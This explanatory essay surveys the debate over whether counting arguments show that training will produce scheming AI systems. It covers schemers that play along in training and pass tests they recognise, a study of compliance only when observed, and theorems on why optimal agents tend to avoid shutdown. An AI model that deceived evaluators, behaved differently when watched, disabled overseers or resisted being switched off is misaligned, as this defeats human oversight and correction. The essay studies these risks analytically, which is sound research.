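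A 20-bit space contains about a million possible schemers, each with a millionth of the weight of the unfinished description, so together they have all of it. A 40-bit space contains about a trillion, each with a trillionth of the weight. The total is the same however many goals there are, and in this sense Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

The comparison then depends on how many bits it takes to specify the intended goal and how many extra bits a schemer needs to work out when to play along. If the intended goal takes 20 bits and the scheming takes 15, schemers as a group are favoured by 32 to 1. If the scheming takes 25, the intended system is favoured by 32 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that schemers are not necessarily favoured just because they can have almost any goal.

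Byrnes deals with the other half by assuming a powerful system that can already plan and deceive. He agrees that counting is evidence against a network having those abilities, since few networks do, but claims that their rarity no longer matters once we assume the abilities. Carlsmith is less sure that they require no extra parameters, because a schemer's additional reasoning might need some of its own.

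Carlsmith also roughly estimates how many parameters it takes to specify a goal. A capable system will have to understand concepts like honesty and reward anyway, so its goal only needs to point to one of them. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with a simpler goal could use at most around 50 fewer parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. He considers this a very small advantage.

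In Byrnes's calculation, however, 50 bits is a factor of about 10¹⁵. The difference comes from how simplicity is supposed to help. Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal most plausibly helps by freeing parameters that the network can use to earn more reward, and 50 parameters would hardly matter for that. If training instead halves the probability of a goal for each extra bit, 50 bits could easily decide the outcome. The best evidence for this kind of weighting comes from the functions computed by small networks, which are very different from the goals of large ones.

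Carlsmith also considers what would happen if training very strongly favoured simple goals and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal. Training should then produce a schemer with that goal, even if the training was entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of this and expects a system's goals to have more to do with what came up in training. But if training makes the concepts it involves easier to turn into goals, it should also make the intended goal and reward easier to adopt as goals.

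Byrnes limits his claim to systems that are capable of scheming. The CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of it, and he isn't sure that current language models are capable of it either. If scheming is ruled out for some other reason, he would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe.

### Tests before deployment

A network that has only memorised its training data will usually do badly on examples the developers held back. This test works because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training data and nothing leads the network to treat them differently. But a schemer has a reason to behave differently during tests, and if it can tell that it is being tested, it will pass with the same result as a system that has the intended goal.

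*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of system that can all earn the highest reward in training. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something closely tied to keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour. "Schemers" want that influence as a means to something else. "Kludges" have a collection of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that these systems may act alike in training but very differently in deployment. For instance, a system that wants long-run power might disable its overseers, while one that wants a high score on the current task may have no reason to.

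Some experimental evidence suggests that reward can leave such differences in place. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that training could strengthen a tendency to comply only when observed, which earned the same reward as always complying. A control model without the traits the researchers had implanted mostly did not show this effect.

Tests can still catch a schemer that makes mistakes. Developers can present it with fake opportunities to misbehave, and if it can't reliably tell these from real ones, it may reveal itself. A schemer that avoids every doubtful opportunity is harder to catch, but it also does less harm while it waits.

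The theorem compares a fixed hypothesis with a fixed target, but according to the follow-up essay, the motives of AI systems are likely to change during deployment, especially if the systems gain better memory, communicate more with each other, and can influence their own learning. Testing a system before deployment can't fully cover motives it acquires later.

### What to count over

All of this assumes a set of goals to count. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows how much can depend on the choice of set. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle.

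One method is to choose the chord's two endpoints at random. We can then turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

Alternatively, we can choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

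We can also choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within the concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads its choices evenly over something, and the phrase "at random" doesn't specify which method to use. Belrose and Pope cite the puzzle in their case against the principle of indifference. They add that coins and dice are misleading examples, because people design them to give each result equally often. If we applied indifference to a die's resting angle, we would expect it to balance on a corner or an edge most of the time.

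The ten-level world has the same ambiguity, even though all its policies fit on a short list. If we give the eight policies equal probability, the intended one gets 12.5%. If we instead give equal probability to zero, one, two and three mistakes in the unseen levels, it gets 25%. If we count only two cases, the intended policy and any other, and give them equal probability, it gets 50%.

Uniform counting is harder to apply to goals than to functions because there is no agreed list of possible goals. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals, instead of a count. Treating his four kinds of system as equally likely would give schemers a probability of 25%. (His own estimate of about 25% didn't come from this.) Treating individual goals as equally likely, with his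 invented ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals to every one that isn't, would make a schemer practically certain. These two results are further apart than the three answers to Bertrand's puzzle, which range from 1/4 to 1/2.

The choice of measure might not matter if all measures led to the same conclusion. The commenter who defended weighted counting argues that every measure that seems reasonable puts most of the weight on goals people wouldn't want. This is a better argument than uniform counting, but it depends on what "every reasonable measure" covers. If it means most of the mathematically possible measures, we need a way to count measures, which raises the same problem again. Wolpert's average over all distributions had the same difficulty.

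If the argument relies on the measures people have proposed, its strength depends on how closely they resemble real training. One commenter asks why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image classifiers, or language models that follow instructions in many languages after instruction training in English. In those cases too, the behaviour people wanted was a tiny part of what was possible. The challenge is fair, but these successes are all in behaviour that people can check, where a schemer would also behave well.

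Probabilities are hard to give up altogether, because anyone who decides whether to build a powerful AI system is treating some outcomes as likely enough to act on. Uncertainty about the right measure is a reason to distrust a probability near 0 or 1 that comes from a single way of counting.

Bertrand's puzzle has a definite answer once someone specifies how to draw the chord. For an AI system, the corresponding specification is the training process, including the architecture, data, rewards and random starting values. These determine how likely each final setting of the parameters is, even if nobody can calculate the probabilities. *The behavioral selection model* lists counting as a consideration that favours schemers over fitness-seekers, and lists a preference for simplicity separately. A commenter on the essay objects that counting arguments are valid only if they are grounded in the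 neural network's prior. If Byrnes is right that counting and simplicity are the same consideration, listing them separately also risks giving it double weight.

Carlsmith points out that a real computer has a finite number of possible parameter settings, so a literal count is possible in principle. Using that count would require knowing how likely training is to reach each setting and what goal, if any, a system with that setting has. Valle Pérez and colleagues could solve the equivalent problem for their small networks by running each one on every possible input. No one can run a general-purpose AI system on every situation it might meet, and the situations that would expose a schemer may be hard to stage convincingly.

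## The overfitting objection and the dispute over what to count

One way to test a method of counting is to try it on a case where the answer is already known. Belrose and Pope did this in February 2024. They rewrote Carlsmith's strict argument so that it was about ordinary neural networks:

1. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that *overfits*, meaning that it fits its training data but fails on new cases, can do almost anything on the new cases.
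3. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will select a network that overfits.

They argue that the premises here are on firmer ground than the ones about schemers, yet the conclusion is false.

### Four-digit addition

Their worked example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits, from a 2022 paper by Caballero and co-authors. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The network trained on 992 of the problems. A function that fits those can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit is

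19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Specifying a single function from inputs to sums takes about 179 megabytes.

Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these functions get more than half of the unseen problems right, but the answer was too small for their software. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. A typical one of these functions would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right. If SGD sampled uniformly from these functions, the trained network would almost certainly fail to learn addition.

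The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions and nearly all the extra ones are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if researchers adjust the starting values and learning rate to suit the width. The experiments on poisoned minima found plenty of bad functions that networks can represent, so an inability to represent them can't explain this result.

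Many experts reasoned this way before deep learning took off, assuming that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. A popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, illustrates the worry with polynomials: infinitely many of them pass through any given set of points, and almost all predict further points badly.

The example shows that SGD doesn't sample evenly from the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope go much further, and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict argument is very weak but thought this figure far too confident. He found it more plausible that training, including the data, could reward systems that scheme. Belrose replied that there was no need to address this without a concrete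 proposal for how it might happen. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues have since supplied part of such a proposal in their experiments on selective compliance, although they implanted the relevant traits themselves.

### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought the essay had counted the wrong things. He asked its readers to find the faulty step in the following argument.

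1. Some data points lie on a straight line. A learner with a prior like Solomonoff's can either learn the line or memorise the points.
2. There is only one way to implement the line.
3. There are many ways to memorise the points, because a memoriser can do anything it likes elsewhere.
4. So memorising has more total weight than the line.
5. So the learner will memorise.

Belrose and Pope would object to inferring how probable the ways are from how many there are. Hubinger accepts that inference but rejects the second step. The line is a single function, but a vast number of programs compute it, because one can pad the shortest program with comments or other text that the computer ignores.

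Another commenter gave a numerical example in which a network can hold one megabyte of code, or 8,000,000 bits. If memorising the training data takes half of that, the remaining 4,000,000 bits can be anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 versions of the memoriser. A simple algorithm that takes one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so it has 2^7,992,000 versions. Counting every one-megabyte file equally therefore favours the simple algorithm by 2^3,992,000 to one.

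Counting files evenly amounts to a simplicity prior over what the files do, since each extra bit of code that a behavior requires halves the number of files that produce it. This count predicts that networks will learn to add.

The commenter then added a qualification that is important for scheming. A file could run the sensible algorithm on training inputs and output nonsense on everything else. The nonsense can fill the space that the comments took up in the sensible file, so the only extra space needed is for the code that recognises a training input. If that code takes c bits, sensible files outnumber files of this kind by about 2ᶜ to one.

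For the addition problem, c is large. Picking out exactly 992 randomly chosen problems from 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, and even a test that also accepts half of the other problems takes about 1,000. But if training had included only problems whose first number was below 5,000, checking for that might take 20 bits, which would reduce the advantage to a million to one. If the network already made this comparison for some other purpose, the check could take almost no additional bits.

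A schemer has to recognise when misbehaving would serve its goals, but a system that understands its own situation may work much of that out anyway. Hubinger's correction therefore explains why the overfitting argument fails without implying that the scheming argument fails too. It doesn't establish the scheming argument either, because nobody knows how many bits the recognition would take.

#### Tapes and programs

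Belrose denied that any of this applies to neural networks, saying that they don't approximate Solomonoff's prior "in any meaningful sense". If that prior did favour schemers, Belrose argued, this would only be another reason not to use it as a model of deep learning. Hubinger agreed that the prior is wrong in many ways and said that one should replace it with whatever prior comes closest to deep learning while still allowing theoretical reasoning. He said he had used it to expose an error in the essay's logic, not as his reason for expecting deception.

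Hubinger and Belrose also argued over whether Hubinger's prior counts as indifference. Hubinger starts with a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and runs whatever program the tape contains. Belrose objected that this gives short programs exponentially more weight, which is a substantive assumption. Both descriptions fit the same prior, because a random tape is more likely to begin with a particular short program than a particular long one. Being indifferent between tapes therefore means favoring short programs.

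### What Hubinger's talk counted

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, called the comparison with overfitting a straw man. He had told Pope before the essay came out that Hubinger wasn't counting functions. He also doubted that any serious version of the argument had ever assumed a uniform prior. People who make such arguments talk about "bits" and "complexity", which he thought ruled out a uniform prior.

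A reply to Greenblatt quoted Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which compares three kinds of system that would all do well in training. Hubinger names them after religious figures, and what God wants stands for what the developers want. A Christ wants what God wants because he is made the same way. A Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, which describes what God wants. A Pascal, named after the philosopher who argued for belief as a wager, cares about something else and behaves well because he expects to be punished otherwise.

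Hubinger first describes simplicity as the number of bits needed to find a model in the space of possible models, which supports Greenblatt. But he then says we can understand it "as a first pass" by asking "how many models are in each model class". He finds essentially one Christ but more Luthers, because many equivalent Bibles would work. There are still more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything in the world over the long term.

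This looks much more like counting functions or goals than counting programs. By the standard of Hubinger's own exercise, "there is essentially one Christ" makes the same mistake as "there is only one way to implement the line", because a program that implements a Christ can also be padded with comments. Greenblatt himself pointed out that the claim is false of parameter settings, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. The units in a 40-unit layer can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways.

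A listener at the talk asked whether "model space" meant the system's behaviour or its parameters. Hubinger said that he usually meant either the weights or the function over all inputs, and that the match between them was "pretty close" to one-to-one. Experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues on the parameter-function map suggest that it is not.

Greenblatt is probably right about what Hubinger had in mind, but Belrose and Pope didn't invent the version they attacked. Hubinger later explained that he had presented the argument at a very high level. Greenblatt also found the talk sloppy, but thought a better argument could be recovered from it.

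His own version concerns what a capable network has to calculate. To do well in training, it may need to predict many long-run outcomes, but it needs only one prediction of reward, or of something that tracks reward almost perfectly. If we picked one of the network's internal predictions at random and made it the system's goal, we would be much more likely to pick a long-run outcome than reward.

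The addition example doesn't apply to this argument, which counts neither functions nor programs. The argument assumes that the system has a goal slot and already reasons explicitly about how to perform well in training, and Greenblatt accepts that critics can reasonably contest both assumptions. It also requires training to fill the slot by something like a random draw from the network's predictions. Greenblatt has some sympathy with the objection that nobody knows the right measure, and that reward-like goals might have as large a measure as all long-run goals combined.

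### Weighted counts and parameter space

Belrose asked whether a counting argument that gives more weight to shorter programs is just an argument about simplicity. Hubinger distinguishes the two. In what he calls a simplicity argument, which is the one he would usually make, he argues that the simplest objective that leads to deception is simpler than the simplest one that leads to alignment. In a counting argument, he supposes the opposite and relies on the number of deceptive objectives.

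As in the ten-level world, enough long descriptions can together outweigh a short one, so the "counting argument" does depend partly on counting. But the result also depends on how long the descriptions are, and nobody has measured those lengths for goals.

Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If it means "short in an efficient language", and likely things have short names in an efficient language, then calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. Carlsmith had already warned in his report against this sense of "simple", which he called "trivial simplicity". If any of a thousand townspeople is equally likely to be the murderer, then "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it is more probable. Both sides therefore accept that an argument from simplicity needs an independent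 measure of simplicity, plus evidence that training favours what is simple by that measure.

The essay also parodies the simplicity argument. An overfitting network can follow a very simple rule outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. By that reasoning, SGD should tend to produce networks that overfit.

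Carlsmith answered that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a different function everywhere else. The megabyte calculation supports him, since the extra bits are needed to specify the switch. The parody fails for this reason, but the same reason casts doubt on the claim that schemers are simple, because a schemer has to switch too.

Belrose and Pope think that what is known about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They make both points only briefly and promise a later post. The second point is somewhat weaker now that language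 models write out long chains of reasoning, because a model can spread the steps over many passes through the network.

Their most direct challenge concerns counts over parameter settings. It is at least clear why someone counting functions might think there are more schemers, but Belrose argued that the claim that schemers have more parameter settings is empirical and could easily be false. Belrose urged Hubinger to make the argument with the *neural network Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of the functions that very wide networks compute when their parameters are random. Hubinger said that this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

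Neither of them produced the calculation. Without it, there is no basis for saying whether schemers occupy more or less of parameter space than other systems that do well in training.

### Carlsmith on Bob's weekend

Belrose and Pope also parodied the hazy argument. In their version, there seem to be many ways to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantive weight unless there is some further reason to rule it out. Carlsmith accepted the comparison in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that his reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, and said this would have been reasonable before the evidence came in. He argued that someone who knew all the paradoxes of indifference but nothing about machine learning shouldn't have been astonished if SGD had turned out to overfit.

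He then asked how much the failure of one prediction should lower our confidence in the other. Bob's town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Someone counting the options would guess that Bob spent his free time at the cinema, but he went golfing because he prefers golf. Learning this hardly changes where we should expect him to have had dinner.

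The disagreement is about whether overfitting and scheming depend on related biases in SGD, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose SGD is equally likely to lean towards what developers want, in which case overfitting and scheming each have a 5% chance, or away from it, in which case each has a 95% chance. The probability of scheming then starts at 50%. Finding that networks don't overfit raises the probability of the favourable leaning to 95% and lowers the probability of scheming to 9.5%. But if overfitting and scheming depend on unrelated biases, the probability of scheming stays at 50%.

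So Belrose and Pope need a bias that explains why networks generalise and also works against scheming. Carlsmith considers a few candidates. SGD might be biased towards models that behave the same way on training data and new data, but a schemer is in one sense perfectly consistent, since it pursues the same goal throughout. SGD might be biased towards simple models, but whether that works against scheming depends on whether schemers are simple. He would find direct evidence that SGD is biased against schemers far more interesting than a debate about indifference, and says counting would matter much less if such evidence existed.

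The essay makes a very broad claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A commenter called this misleading, arguing that people have learned to predict roughly how a network will generalise, and that they change the data and train again when they dislike the result. On this view, the biases themselves have nothing to do with human wishes. Another commenter argued that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent years finding techniques to prevent it.

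The results of Zhang and colleagues support both sides to some extent. Their networks could generalise well without explicit regularisation, but the best ones used a design that people had developed by trial and error to suit photographs. Trial and error works when failures are visible, but it would do little against a system that behaves well whenever anyone checks.

Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, most of us would start by putting the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass somewhere near one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to be fair, as people design dice. The essay doesn't explain why this is sensible. A co-author replied that a uniform prior is not a safe default, and that the more complicated the process that produces an AI's goals, the less one should expect uniform results. But murders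 have complicated causes too. The difference may be that there is an agreed way to divide a town into people but not to divide up the possible goals.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope have a second argument for readers who still want some form of indifference. Such readers could use Huemer's rule to count goals and dismiss the addition example, which counts behaviours. This works only if goals explain behaviour, a view Belrose and Pope call *goal realism*. They call their own view *goal reductionism*, and add that an AI really learns a collection of habits that different contexts trigger.

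They object that a separate goal slot would be wasteful, and also argue that a system's explicit objective needn't be the goal it pursues. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past plans estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

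Increasing N makes the search more powerful, so it finds plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It doesn't produce an agent that schemes to avoid lawsuits. Plans to blackmail the hospital's managers wouldn't score especially well, because the classifier gives high scores to features that marked safe plans in the past, and blackmail isn't one of them.

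This is a good reason not to infer a system's goals from the name of one of its parts. But the hospital system judges plans by their resemblance to earlier plans, whereas Carlsmith's argument is about systems that predict the consequences of their actions. A system that did this accurately would rank blackmail highly if blackmail worked. According to a footnote in the essay, real inner search processes would look quite different from the one in the hospital system, though they would have similar dynamics.

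Carlsmith replied that explicit goals help explain human behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and understand that the ticket will get them there. If AI systems plan this way, they have goals in a strong enough sense for his argument. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if a system's goals were only descriptions of its behaviour.

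Barnett thought the dispute over realism made little difference, since people will deliberately build systems that have goals in the ordinary sense. Belrose said the essay was never meant to deny that some AIs will be "well-described as having goals", and that it attacked realism only to block a defence of indifference based on Huemer, so anyone who already rejects indifference can ignore that attack.

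A commenter disputed the essay's claim that evolution and SGD need only produce good behaviour in likely situations, citing birth rates that have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. Evolution produced people who reproduced reliably in past conditions, but many behave differently now that conditions have changed. This problem exists whether or not people have precise inner goals.

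### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought a version of the argument to a much larger audience. Its online FAQ includes the question of why an AI would steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward, and gives the answer "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cited this answer as an example of what Belrose and Pope meant to refute. The defender of weighted counting replied that, on any reasonable guess at the network's prior, the unwanted ways of generalising "vastly outweigh" the wanted ones. The first commenter objected that the same argument would predict failure where deep learning already succeeds. Neither gave a calculation that would distinguish those successes from the feared failures.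 The first commenter had, however, become less sure of the essay, and cut an initial rating of "a very grudging +9" to +1 in response to Byrnes's comment about schemers.

Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), written with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, his co-founders at Mechanize. They complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. The exchanges over counting partly support this complaint. Hubinger weighs programs, Greenblatt samples internal predictions, and Carlsmith relies on an intuition that he declines to formalise, so refuting one argument does not refute the other two.

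Gyges nevertheless thinks that several arguments contain the same mistake. Gyges compares the case for inevitable AI doom with creationist arguments about proteins, with the idea that the no-free-lunch theorems make optimisation hopeless, and with a claim about human-like AI by van Rooij and colleagues, who illustrate it with the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations possible in a fifteen-minute conversation.

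Gyges quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, to show that proponents of the counting argument have a random draw in mind. That statement is conditional and leaves open whether training resembles random generation. The 2025 book offers better evidence when it describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges argues that such extreme odds make sense only as a comparison of the sizes of spaces, because ordinary doubts about whether engineers will succeed would leave them some real chance. Unequal weights on possible goals could in principle produce extreme odds too, but those weights would have to come from facts about training, which "no matter how it was trained" sets aside.

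Gyges also uses one of Yudkowsky's own examples against him. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on possible minds mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner. AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that the no-free-lunch theorem fails under that prior. This is correct, but their result concerns predicting labels better than chance and doesn't establish which goals a system will have. Hubinger used the same prior to show how to make a counting argument properly.

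Gyges also criticizes the preference of Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues for enhancing human intelligence through genetics before building advanced AI. This preference makes sense only if careful changes to human minds tend to produce other acceptable minds. Gyges asks why careful changes to existing AI systems shouldn't work the same way. One answer is that people know a good deal about what other people want, but they can reason the same way about existing AI systems only to the extent that they can tell what those systems want.

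*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position between Carlsmith's and that of Belrose and Pope. It accepts that counting provides some evidence, but argues that this evidence should carry less weight the further the count is from how developers train systems. It compares ways of counting to map projections: a set of goals can look large or small depending on how one represents the possible minds, just as Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map.

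A commenter proposed instead counting something concrete, namely every possible setting of the weights in a network like GPT-2 but with a quadrillion layers. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, the commenter argued, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill people.

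The two sides were closer than they sounded. The commenter had suggested, using numbers invented on the spot, that a random superintelligent network has about a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, that starting from a network trained on human text raises the chance to around 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%. On those figures, the difference between near-certain doom and even odds comes entirely from beliefs about what training does.

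## Proved results that range over all reward functions

Some claims about all possible goals have been proved, unlike the odds in that exchange, which were invented. One theorem is about inferring what a person wants from what they do. Others are about the goals for which an agent would do best to stay switched on. All of them represent goals as reward functions.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

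A father who loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a no-free-lunch theorem. They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how well or badly the person pursues what they want. The observer knows the person's entire policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) that explains it, so that p(R) = π.

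For every policy π, any reward function R can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner p outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Watching for longer can't help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors that applies to a machine meant to find out what people want and then help them get it. The result implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. For example, if the machine makes a single choice between two actions and the worst mistake loses 2 points, flipping a coin limits its expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees less.

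#### Adding a simplicity prior

A simplicity prior gets round the original no-free-lunch theorem, so it is natural to try one here. The trouble is that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- (p_π, 0), where the planner p_π always outputs π and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- (p_g, R_π), where the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to all others.
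- (−p_g, −R_π), where the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for all others.

All three reproduce the father's play exactly. In the first, he wants nothing and moves his pieces by reflex, so a machine that adopted this reward function would have no reason to do anything. In the second, he wants to make precisely the moves he makes, so he never makes a mistake, and the machine would copy his blunders. In the third, he hates every move he makes and always picks the worst one available, so the machine would play any move except his.

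The absurd pairs are short because each can be described with only the father's policy and a few fixed instructions. Suppose his real planner and reward function together take a million bits to describe. Running the planner on the reward function produces his policy, so the policy's shortest description can't be much longer than a million bits. The shortest description of each absurd pair can't be much longer than that either, and it may be much shorter.

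The real pair also has a negated version, (−p, −R), in which the father wants to lose but always acts as if he wanted to win. Its description differs from that of the real pair by two minus signs.

Even if the absurd pairs were only 20 bits longer than the real one, a simplicity prior would give the real one about a million times their weight. Mindermann and Armstrong treat small differences like this as ties. They conjecture that the real pair contains a lot of information that the policy alone doesn't. They need this to be true to show that simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the real one.

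Their evidence for it comes from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to specify what people would pay, while a planner and reward function must also specify how much of each price is preference and how much is bias. People disagree about this split, and sometimes change their minds about which choices are rational.

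This shows that human judgements about rationality are complicated, but the conjecture could still be false. If brains contain something like separate values and planning, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might already include both, so specifying the real pair would add almost no length. The mirror-image problem would remain, because the real pair need not be shorter than its mirror image.

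Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what other people want, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A machine could start with similar assumptions, which the researchers call "normative assumptions". They mention one early attempt, in which the planner starts out approximately rational and then adjusts to fit a person's systematic errors.

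#### Observers and training

This theorem is about an observer inferring goals, and it has no direct bearing on which goals training will produce. All the pairs that explain a policy lead to the same behaviour in every situation, including those that arise only after training. A schemer and a system with the intended goal behave differently in some of those situations, so they have different policies. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect unwanted behaviour. It is a reason to doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a system wants, although researchers can also look inside an AI system, which the observer in the theorem can't do.

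### Switching off and staying on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This is the *instrumental convergence* thesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it for agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many states.

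Suppose an AI system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between two others, A and B. Its reward function gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

| Off | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
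| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same example with Pac-Man, who can go left and be killed by a ghost or go right and reach a cherry or an apple.

The proof takes any order in which being off has the highest value and swaps that value with A's or with B's. Each swap gives an order in which staying on is best, and no two swaps give the same order. So staying on is best in at least two orders for every one in which switching off is best. With n outcomes available to a system that stays on, the ratio is n to 1, so with a thousand outcomes, staying on would be best in 1,000 out of every 1,001 orders.

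The general results have this form. For every reward function R,

(number of rearrangements of R that favour staying on) ≥ n × (number that favour switching off).

Turner and colleagues proved the case n = 1 for a range of environments. Their result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no tendency to avoid shutdown, because later options add nothing to that reward.

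Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to larger n and to agents that don't act optimally. Their results require only that a decision-making process be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that rearranging its reward function can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. For example, a process that switches itself off regardless of its reward function isn't retargetable.

They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts in one room of a temple. If the reward depends on which screen is showing after 1,000 steps, nearly all rearrangements favour leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, can't find its way out of that room, so no rearrangement will make it leave. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents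 that seek power.

The result depends on what one rearranges. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards belong to the moves, four-fifths of the rearrangements favour a move that kills it, but if rewards belong to the outcomes that follow, most favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli make this distinction and consider retargetability through rewards on moves less worrying but also less useful. The size of n also varies, and when the reward depends only on which items the player is carrying, their argument for leaving the first room guarantees a ratio of only 1 to 1.

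### Most rearrangements and the most likely goal

These theorems use the same symmetry as the search theorems. If all rearrangements of a reward function are equally likely, "four of the six orders" becomes a probability of two-thirds. Search algorithms perform equally well on average because they learn a value only by checking it. The agent here knows all the values and takes the best, so an option that gives access to more outcomes can be more likely to include the best one.

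Without that condition, the count doesn't determine a probability. Suppose training has a 40% chance of producing each of the two orders that favour switching off, and a 5% chance of producing each of the other four. Staying on is still best in four of the six orders, but the chance that training produces one of those four is only 20%.

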